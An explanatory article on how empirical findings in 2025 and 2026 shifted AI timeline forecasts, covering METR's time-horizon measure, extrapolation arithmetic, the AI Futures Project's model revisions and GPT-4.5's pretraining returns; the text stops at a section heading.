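# Empirical findings of 2025 that led forecasters to expect advanced AI later

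## How a finding changes a forecast date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or matching human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Forecasters have built timelines from surveys of researchers, comparisons between computers and the human brain, growth in AI companies' revenue, and trends in AI systems' test results. During 2025 several well-known forecasters moved their dates about one to four years later. They cited findings including modest gains from larger training runs, a new flagship model that only matched the existing trend, and a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In 2026 many of them moved their dates earlier.

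To work out how a finding changes a forecast date, forecasters need a model of what determines the date, though a rough one is enough for most purposes. Some discouraging results don't change the date at all, while a small change in a measured rate can move it by years.

### Medians and milestones

Forecasters usually spread probability over many dates and quote the median, the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. At the end of 2025, for example, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085 in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). When a distribution stretches this far into later dates, the single most likely year (the mode) usually falls before the median, so a reader who confuses the two may think a forecaster has changed their mind when they haven't.

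The date also depends on the milestone. Lifland's figures are for the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The project's earlier models, from April 2025, used a somewhat stronger milestone called the Superhuman Coder (SC), an AI as productive as the company would be if all its programmers matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each. Other forecasters ask when AI will do all of AI research and development, including choosing and coding the experiments. A median for one milestone is weak evidence of a change in the median for another.

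### The time horizon

Most of the forecasts at issue lean on one measure of ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it for METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation; an eight-hour one is to speed up a financial testing tool by writing custom code for graphics chips. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times, and for each system the researchers fitted a curve:

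probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and h and β are fitted for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the system's probability of completing the task is one half, so h is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which that probability is 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

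A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the AI can do, measured by the time a person would need, and not how long the AI works alone. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. Human time is also only a rough measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

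The measure attracted forecasters because it grew at a regular rate. The best available horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

### The simplest extrapolation

If the doubling time stays constant, the date follows from three numbers:

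years to milestone = doubling time in years × log2(threshold ÷ starting level)

The starting level is today's horizon, the threshold is the horizon at which the milestone counts as achieved, and the logarithm is the number of doublings between them. Kwa and colleagues used a threshold of one working month (167 hours), partly because a new employee starts to become useful after about that long.

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Dividing by four to six gives 23 to 34 minutes at 80% reliability, and 25 minutes is a reasonable working figure (the choice within that range changes the answer by only three months). Reaching one working month, or 10,020 minutes, requires a 401-fold increase, which is 8.6 doublings. At 170 days per doubling, that takes four years. Ryan Greenblatt reached the same figure in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*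 (2025). The 170-day doubling time comes from the same source, as do the figures used below of 135 days for 2025 alone and 210 days for the longer run.

The table shows how the answer responds when one assumption changes and the rest stay put.

| Assumption | Years to a one-month horizon at 80%, or to the threshold stated |
|---|---|
| Base case: start at 25 minutes, double every 170 days | 4.0 |
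| Double every 135 days | 3.2 |
| Double every 210 days | 5.0 |
| Start at half the level | 4.5 |
| Threshold ten times higher | 5.6 |
| Threshold of a hundred working years | 8.8 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 2.8 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 6.0 |
| Growth of the horizon halves after two years | 6.0 |

An error in the doubling time recurs at every doubling still to come, so each extra day delays the forecast date by 8.6 days here, and a change from 135 days to 170 delays it by about ten months. An error in the starting level shifts the date only once. If GPT-5's time horizon were half what METR measured, the date would move back by one doubling time, which is less than six months. Kwa and colleagues made the same point with OpenAI's earlier o1 model, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. In their example, a doubling time twice as long would delay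 a one-month horizon by 4.8 years, and a starting horizon half as long would delay it by 0.6 years.

Estimates of an individual model's time horizon are imprecise. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. He said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, officially 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He added that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, because two fitted numbers determine the whole curve. In the worked example, an error of a factor of two moves the forecast date by half a year in either direction.

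The doubling time is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, moved to different testing software and re-measured old models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, the horizons of early GPT-4 versions fell, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. If the 80% horizon rose in the same proportion, using GPT-5's new horizon and the new doubling time in the formula makes the one-month date a little over a year earlier, even though no AI system had changed. The trend therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as on the AI systems, and METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

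The threshold has the weakest evidence of all. Nobody knows what horizon would let an AI replace a company's programmers. In the same December 2025 publication, Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% was enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. The forecast dates for those two thresholds are almost five years apart in the table. Measurement can't settle the question soon, because METR considers readings above 16 hours, a tenth of the one-month threshold, unreliable with its present tasks. Its plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

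### What fuller models add

A constant doubling time depends on underlying causes that may change. Two of them are the compute (the quantity of calculation) used to train a model and the efficiency with which software turns compute into ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers combine the two into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. If better methods and data let a company reach a given level of ability with a fifth of the compute, its existing chips can do the work of five times as many. The rate of efficiency improvement is very uncertain. The article gives a personal best guess, not an estimate by Epoch AI as a whole, of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

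Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connected effective compute to the time horizon. Their starting equation, in words, is:

growth of the time horizon = return on compute × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

Growth here means the number of tenfold increases per year, and the return on compute is the number of tenfold increases in the horizon for each tenfold increase in compute. A doubling time combines input growth and the return on compute, while the equation separates them. The doubling time lengthens if input growth slows, which can happen when chips, money or electricity run short, or if the return on compute falls, so that another tenfold increase in compute adds less ability than it used to.

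Whitfill and colleagues then assumed that software efficiency improves only as fast as the supply of compute for experiments allows, which makes horizon growth proportional to compute growth. As a check, they compared small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, with some levelling off at the top, though they did not regard two families as decisive. OpenAI's spending projections imply slower compute growth from about 2028. With those projections, the model puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the doublings come after the slowdown begins.

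How much a compute slowdown delays the forecast depends on whether software progress also slows. If compute growth halves two years into the worked example and software depends wholly on compute, the one-month horizon takes six years instead of four. The delay is much smaller if software efficiency keeps improving regardless. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) roughly guesses that efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold. Compute then supplies only 37% of the growth in effective compute, and the one-month horizon arrives after four and a half years. Forecasters who expect the same compute slowdown can therefore differ by a year and a half on when that horizon arrives.

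Trend shape is a further complication. On an exponential trend every doubling takes equally long. On a superexponential one each takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, and N doublings, the first of length D, take

D × (1 − rᴺ) ÷ (1 − r)

With r at 0.9 and a first doubling of 170 days, the 8.6 doublings in the example take 2.8 years. As N grows without limit, the total time approaches D ÷ (1 − r), or 1,700 days, so under this formula the horizon becomes infinite in under five years.

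An AI that could do everything human experts can, at whatever length, would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so the trend in time horizons must bend upward at some point if such an AI ever arrives, but this doesn't establish when. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the record from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Kwa warned that the parameter for this bend in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Using his own median parameters, Kokotajlo found that replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one delayed the date by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent pace, the exponential version gave 2030.

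A statistical reanalysis suggests that doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems and compared that with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But the leading models' 80% horizons rose through the two-to-30-minute range during 2024 and 2025, and nearly all of the 8.6 doublings in the example lie beyond it. A doubling time measured in that range may be too short for the rest.

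Finally, AI does part of the work of improving AI. METR's February 2026 model uses the simplest treatment, in which AI handles a fraction f of research tasks so quickly that only the rest take time. This speeds up research labour by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). In January 2026, Kwa guessed that f was between a quarter and a half, which gives a factor of 1.33 to 2. If f were nine tenths, the factor would be 10. Coding uplift is the corresponding factor for programmers alone, with 1x meaning no effect. Kokotajlo has said that he would rather extrapolate uplift than horizons if good data existed.

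Doubling research labour does not double the pace of progress, because experiments also need compute and each further gain in efficiency tends to be harder to find. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 model did not account for this. Its December successor corrected the omission, and the date for a Superhuman Coder under median parameters moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect from AI doing research, one to slower projected growth in compute and staff, one to including experiment compute as an input, and one to revised parameters, mostly for the time horizon. The project says improved modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

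METR counts 33 parameters in the December model and built a simpler alternative with eight. The simpler model leaves out superexponential growth and does not allow for full automation of research, yet its median date for 99% automation of AI research and development is 2032. That date depends most on how quickly returns to software research diminish and how much additional ability AI needs to automate further tasks. Kwa calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses", so the agreement with other models deserves limited weight.

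### Where a finding enters, and how it can enter twice

The effect of a finding depends on which part of the forecast it affects. A lower test result for the newest model changes the starting level. Results over a year or two may change the doubling time, or the shape of the trend if successive doublings are getting longer or shorter. Evidence that a larger training run added little ability affects the estimated return on compute, and evidence that the next run is unaffordable affects estimated input growth. A trial that times programmers with and without AI tools helps estimate uplift.

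Poor performance on real work is harder to account for because it could change either of two inputs. A forecaster can conclude that the tests overstate ability and lower the starting level, or keep the measured level and raise the level required for the milestone. Either change has the same effect in the formula, which depends only on the ratio between the two levels. If real work is ten times as demanding as the tests imply, either adjustment makes the date a year and a half later. A forecaster who makes both counts the same finding twice and makes the date three years later.

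Some findings do not affect any of the forecast's inputs. Firms often take years to reorganise around a technology that already works, a delay known as deployment lag. Small measured effects on employment or productivity may reflect only this lag, in which case forecasters have reason to change the date when they expect AI to visibly do the work, but not the date when they expect it to be able to.

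The easiest way to count a finding twice is to adjust a forecast for both a slower trend and a possible cause of it. Suppose a forecaster had expected horizons to double every 135 days and now expects 170, which makes growth about a fifth slower. The forecaster also learns that the returns from larger training runs have weakened by about a fifth. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, the return on compute is one of the factors that produce horizon growth, so the weaker returns may fully explain the slower trend. Lengthening the doubling time to 170 days for the trend, and then by the same proportion again for the returns, gives 214 days and delays the one-month horizon by a further year that the evidence doesn't support.

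A forecaster can adjust a date twice, once for each of two findings, when the findings concern different periods. For example, a trend measured through 2025 doesn't reflect a limit on compute spending that would take effect in 2028, so the forecaster has to account for that limit separately. The same reasoning applies to findings that bring dates forward. The doubling time for 2025 already reflects the help AI gave researchers that year, so only an increase in that help should shorten it further.

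A forecast date can also move later because the forecaster rules out a faster scenario, even if progress keeps to the trend and no central estimate changes. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance to a sudden leap that would bring the milestone within two years, and 80% to the ordinary trend. The overall median is then the date by which the milestone has a 37.5% chance of being reached under the trend scenario alone, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. If the leap doesn't come and the forecaster rules it out, the median moves to the later date by which that chance is 50%.

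## Who moved their forecasts in 2025, and what they said moved them

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have left the most detailed record of how forecasters changed their minds in 2025. Both helped write that year's best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its own programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, by about the end of that year. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed their past median forecasts, with the reasons they gave at the time, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

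They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar than the AC or the SC. The table also gives the median from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, as reported by Wiblin (2026) in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* Metaculus users were predicting when someone will first announce a general AI system, so their dates aren't directly comparable with the others.

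| Forecaster and milestone | Stated in | Median date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | January 2025 | 2027 | No change since late 2022 |
| | February 2025 | 2028 | An argument about the gaps between passing benchmarks and doing the real job; the "pretraining slowdown" |
| | August 2025 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt's reassessment after GPT-5 |
| | November 2025 | 2030 | Events running somewhat slower than the scenario |
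| | January 2026 | December 2030 | Mostly the new AI Futures Model, which he followed over his own intuition |
| Lifland, AGI | December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the project's first model; better scores than he expected on a test of AI research skill |
| | April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of that model, with SC medians of 2027 and 2028 |
| | July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
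| | November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |
| | January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with a later AC date and faster progress after it |
| Metaculus users, first general AI system | January 2025 | July 2031 | None recorded |
| | January 2026 | November 2033 | None recorded |

When a forecaster named only a year, the project plots the middle of that year, so differences of a few months mean little. Plotted this way, Kokotajlo's median shifted later by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's shifted by the same amount between April 2025 and January 2026.

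The forecasters differed more in their reasons than in how far they moved their forecasts. Kokotajlo mostly cited events, although he first changed his forecast in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published and before most of the year's findings. He changed it again in August, following Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had concluded that much larger training runs and far more reinforcement learning had produced no sudden leap.

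Lifland's median forecast was 2035 in mid-2024. It fell to 2032 and then 2031, largely because the project's first model gave earlier dates than he expected. Between April and November 2025 it returned to 2035, largely because he and his colleagues corrected and then replaced that model. The slowdown trial contributed to one step of the return. Most of this four-year shift therefore seems to have reversed the first model's effect on his forecast the year before.

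A Metaculus median doesn't show why forecasters changed their estimates, but Wiblin offers an explanation. He says that reasoning models, trained on problems with checkable answers, did not become good at untidy tasks such as booking a flight, and that much of their improvement came from increasing compute at a rate companies could not sustain. A senior employee at an AI company told him that strong transfer from checkable to uncheckable work had been one plausible route to very rapid progress, and that evidence from 2025 had basically ruled it out. Ruling out that route would move a median later even if the central trend held. Wiblin added that he wasn't very confident in his explanation, because companies had so far always found something new to scale up when an older method stopped producing gains.

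Changes were common among forecasters who revise their dates often, but some forecasters did not move at all. Since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2028, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has named 2029 since 1999, according to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic kept to its prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt judged that prediction unlikely to come true.

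### The most likely year and the median

Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. After the new model came out in December 2025, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared its dates with the scenario's date of 2027. That was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, when they published the scenario, and their medians were already later. They had said so in a note added to the scenario's foreword in November 2025.

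The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 48% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, and the median is late 2029. If a journalist quotes the mode in April and the median in December, the forecast appears to slip by more than two years even though the forecaster hasn't changed it.

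Forecasts should be compared median to median and mode to mode, as Lifland did in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded early that year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 at publication to about 2030, while his most likely year was now around 2028 or 2029. He still gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

Lifland also explained why the scenario kept its 2027 date even though the median of its lead author, Kokotajlo, had moved later by publication. His median was 2027 when the team began drafting in early 2024. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, and every author still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

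The newspapers compounded this mistake by attributing to Kokotajlo the results for Lifland's parameters, which the project's website displayed by default. Kokotajlo expects AGI several years sooner than Lifland does. Together, the two mistakes can produce a gap of about eight years, from the scenario's 2027 to Lifland's median of January 2035. That is more than double the change in Lifland's own median since publication.

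The project also sometimes sets every parameter of its model to its median value and runs the model once. The resulting date, which readers can easily mistake for a median, need not match the median of thousands of runs with varied parameters, and neither has to match what the forecaster believes after allowing for the model's faults. In Lifland's April 2025 work on the SC alone, a single run of one version with median parameters gives January 2027, the model output he compared with his own view is December 2028, and his own view is 2030.

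The gap between the median dates for two milestones can differ from the median time between them. In the interview, Lifland put his AC median at about 2032 and his AGI median at about 2035, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. The time until the AC and the time from the AC to AGI both have long tails, so the median of their sum is longer than the sum of their medians.

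### The accounting behind a five-year shift

The largest reported change was a five-year delay in a model's SC date between its April and December 2025 versions. Both dates use Lifland's median parameters and assume superexponential growth in the time horizon. With exponential growth, the April version would have given September 2028, and the shift would have been three and a quarter years. The AI Futures Project broke the five years down roughly as follows.

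| Change to the model | Delay to the SC date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

The two-year item combines two faults in the old model. One was that the model did not account for diminishing returns. It implied that if research speed doubled and stayed at that level, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, an assumption its developers had not noticed.

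The other fault was in the old model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the SC arrives. The model assumed that an AI halfway to the SC, measured in tenfold increases of effective compute, would also be halfway there in the logarithm of its effect on research speed. If the SC multiplied that speed by 25, for instance, an AI at the halfway point would already multiply it by five. The December model assumes that these intermediate systems help much less. About half of the difference came from fixing a programming bug, and half from replacing a formula that now seemed too optimistic.

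Neither fault is related to what AI systems did in 2025. In the interview, Lifland credited two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger who writes as titotal, with pointing out problems in the model. Omitting experiment compute was a similar mistake. Correcting these mistakes accounts for about three of the five years, and the project could have made all the corrections in April. If the contributions add up, which is only approximately true because the model's parts interact, a corrected April model would have put the SC around the start of 2030.

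This leaves at most two years of the shift, and probably less, for anything that happened during 2025. The updated parameters include 0.6 years for an 80% time horizon that grew more slowly than expected. The slower growth in compute and staff is a revised projection, and the breakdown doesn't separate new information from rethinking. New evidence plausibly explains between half a year and two years of the model's shift, which fits the project's own view that the modelling mattered more.

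Lifland's own forecast moved less than his model's because he had never fully trusted the model and had already allowed for unknown mistakes in it. His SC median in April was 2030, and his AC median in December was mid-2032. Because the AC is an easier milestone than the SC, his forecast for the same milestone probably moved by somewhat more than two years.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) offers a way to estimate the effect of 2025's events without the model. It compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would start about eleven months later and run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data in July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%,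 which by the same arithmetic reduces the delay to seven months.

Those estimates depend on which predictions one counts and how one averages them. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February. The estimates also leave out the slower growth in compute and staff that both men expected later in the decade. Still, a delay of less than a year to automated coding agrees fairly well with the low end of the model's range. The events of 2025 did lengthen the AI Futures Project's timelines, but they explain only a minority of the headline five-year change.

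The argument doesn't necessarily apply to other forecasters. Kokotajlo cited the pace of progress when he moved his forecast in August and November, and no one has identified a faulty model that Metaculus users shared.

### Earlier dates in 2026

When the December model appeared, Kokotajlo wrote that he would move his forecast dates earlier if benchmark trends held or accelerated, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

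The trends held over the next three months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved earlier, by about a year and a half. Both men were then roughly back to their forecasts from the summer of 2025.

The project gave several reasons. It adopted METR's enlarged set of tasks and added newly measured models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Partly as a result, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The project also cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had reached an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three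 years to one. On an exponential trend, that removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time.

These reasons are more empirical than those behind the December shift, but not entirely empirical. METR's new task set changed the measured trend even though the AI systems had not changed. Opus 4.6 also affected Kokotajlo's forecast in two ways. Its time horizon supported the faster trend, and he lowered the threshold because he found the model impressive in general. Both adjustments were justified only if the model had impressed him in ways that its time horizon did not capture.

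Other people changed direction over the same winter. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that his profession was being "dramatically refactored", but gave no new date. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called his January episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. By July his timelines had shortened by about a year, partly because of useful agents, soaring revenue and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research. He could then imagine full automation of AI research and development in 2027, which would have shocked him in January.

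In its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier but changed its method considerably (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It gave most weight to coding uplift, with revenue and time horizons as alternatives. It extrapolated uplift minus one, so that zero means no effect. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for the AC. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date.

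In the August update, the forecasters also began giving dates that assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible. They had never made clear whether their earlier dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and different forecasters had assumed different things, which affects any comparison with the earlier figures.

A much larger change came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that share corresponds to AI speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

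Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone, which falls between the AC and the TED-AI, is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They called METR's report the biggest single influence on the change.

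They arrived at 2027 by several methods. Simple extrapolations of recent trends, which did not allow for further acceleration, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

The result counted against the model, which had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speedup of 1.7x by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group. The largest part of the five-year shift had come from lowering the estimate of how much AI helps research before coding is fully automated, and METR's estimate concerns nearly the same thing. The forecasters judged the measured speedup to be five months ahead of the original scenario. The correction for diminishing returns was still right in principle, but the December model seems to have discounted the help from intermediate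 systems too heavily.

The case for the November dates depends heavily on one METR report about one company, Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, other forecasters reacted in the same direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, would give superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards shorter timelines because AI was further along in speeding up research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

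Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Patel had been a prominent sceptic in 2025 because AI systems did not learn on the job. Mowshowitz himself put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many of the November changes were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

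In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that forecasters were now moving too fast. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. His main objection was that the findings concern the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman researcher to an AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research that better programming cannot supply. The objection affects only the TED-AI forecast, not the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

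Tadepalli also thought that growth in experiment compute had probably caused some of the acceleration, which would affect both dates. If AI accounted for half of a twofold speedup rather than 80% of it, AI alone would have sped up the work by a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic would still be moving twice as fast as before, but more of that speed would depend on a supply of chips that can't keep growing at its present rate.

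## Larger pretraining runs that gave smaller visible gains

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. For several years AI companies improved their models mainly by enlarging this stage. OpenAI used roughly a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered version of GPT than for the one before, and many forecasters who expected advanced AI soon assumed that such increases would continue and keep improving models. In 2025 several of the largest runs produced models that looked only a little better than cheaper ones.

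### GPT-4.5 and the models around it

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 without saying how much compute it had used to train the model. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* put the figure at about ten times GPT-4's, from five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and twice as much text. Epoch AI estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in *GPT 4.5* that no single cluster had enough chips, so the company had to link several.

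OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the model's launch figures with those of GPT-4o, a smaller and cheaper successor to GPT-4, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
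| Freelance coding jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and knew far more facts than either rival. But it lost badly to o3-mini at mathematics and software repair, two of the skills that forecasters cared about most. (The freelance coding result went the other way and attracted less notice.)

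Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. OpenAI at first wrote in the accompanying technical paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but deleted the line within hours. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had intended the model to be GPT-5, but it never showed the across-the-board improvement that the name implied. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

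In the same month, Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he suspected that the argument about benchmarks and real jobs had convinced him because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown". Journalists had been declaring scaling dead since the previous autumn, so he may not have been reacting to GPT-4.5. He did not estimate how much of the one-year change was due to the slowdown.

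In April 2025, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) and RTÉ both relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve it. According to the report, Meta had moved its target release date from April to June and then to autumn or later, and some staff doubted that the gains over earlier versions justified releasing it.

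OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had very likely used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, the first such drop from one GPT to the next. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company was still buying compute but using it differently.

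### What a tenfold larger run should buy

Researchers call the regularity behind large runs a scaling law. A model's loss, the error in its predictions of text, falls as a power of the training compute C:

loss = floor + k × C⁻ᵃ

The floor is the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers fit k and a to experimental results. If a were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining removable loss by 11%. Each 11% cut would therefore require ten times as much compute as the one before, so a chart of ability against dollars will flatten even when the law holds perfectly.

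Forecasters care about ability rather than loss, and figures from Whitfill and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how ability grows with compute. They found that OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizon, and estimated that software efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year. With the horizon doubling every seven months, these figures imply that increasing training compute tenfold, with nothing else changed, would about triple the horizon. That is 1.6 doublings, or eleven months of progress at the pace of 2019 to 2025.

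GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4. By then OpenAI and its competitors had also improved their data, their training methods and the way models reason before answering. Even if the returns to larger pretraining runs hadn't diminished, a larger run on its own would have looked unimpressive beside models with those other improvements. Disappointment with GPT-4.5 is therefore poor evidence that returns fell, though this doesn't prove that they didn't.

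### Weak returns, better bargains or too few chips

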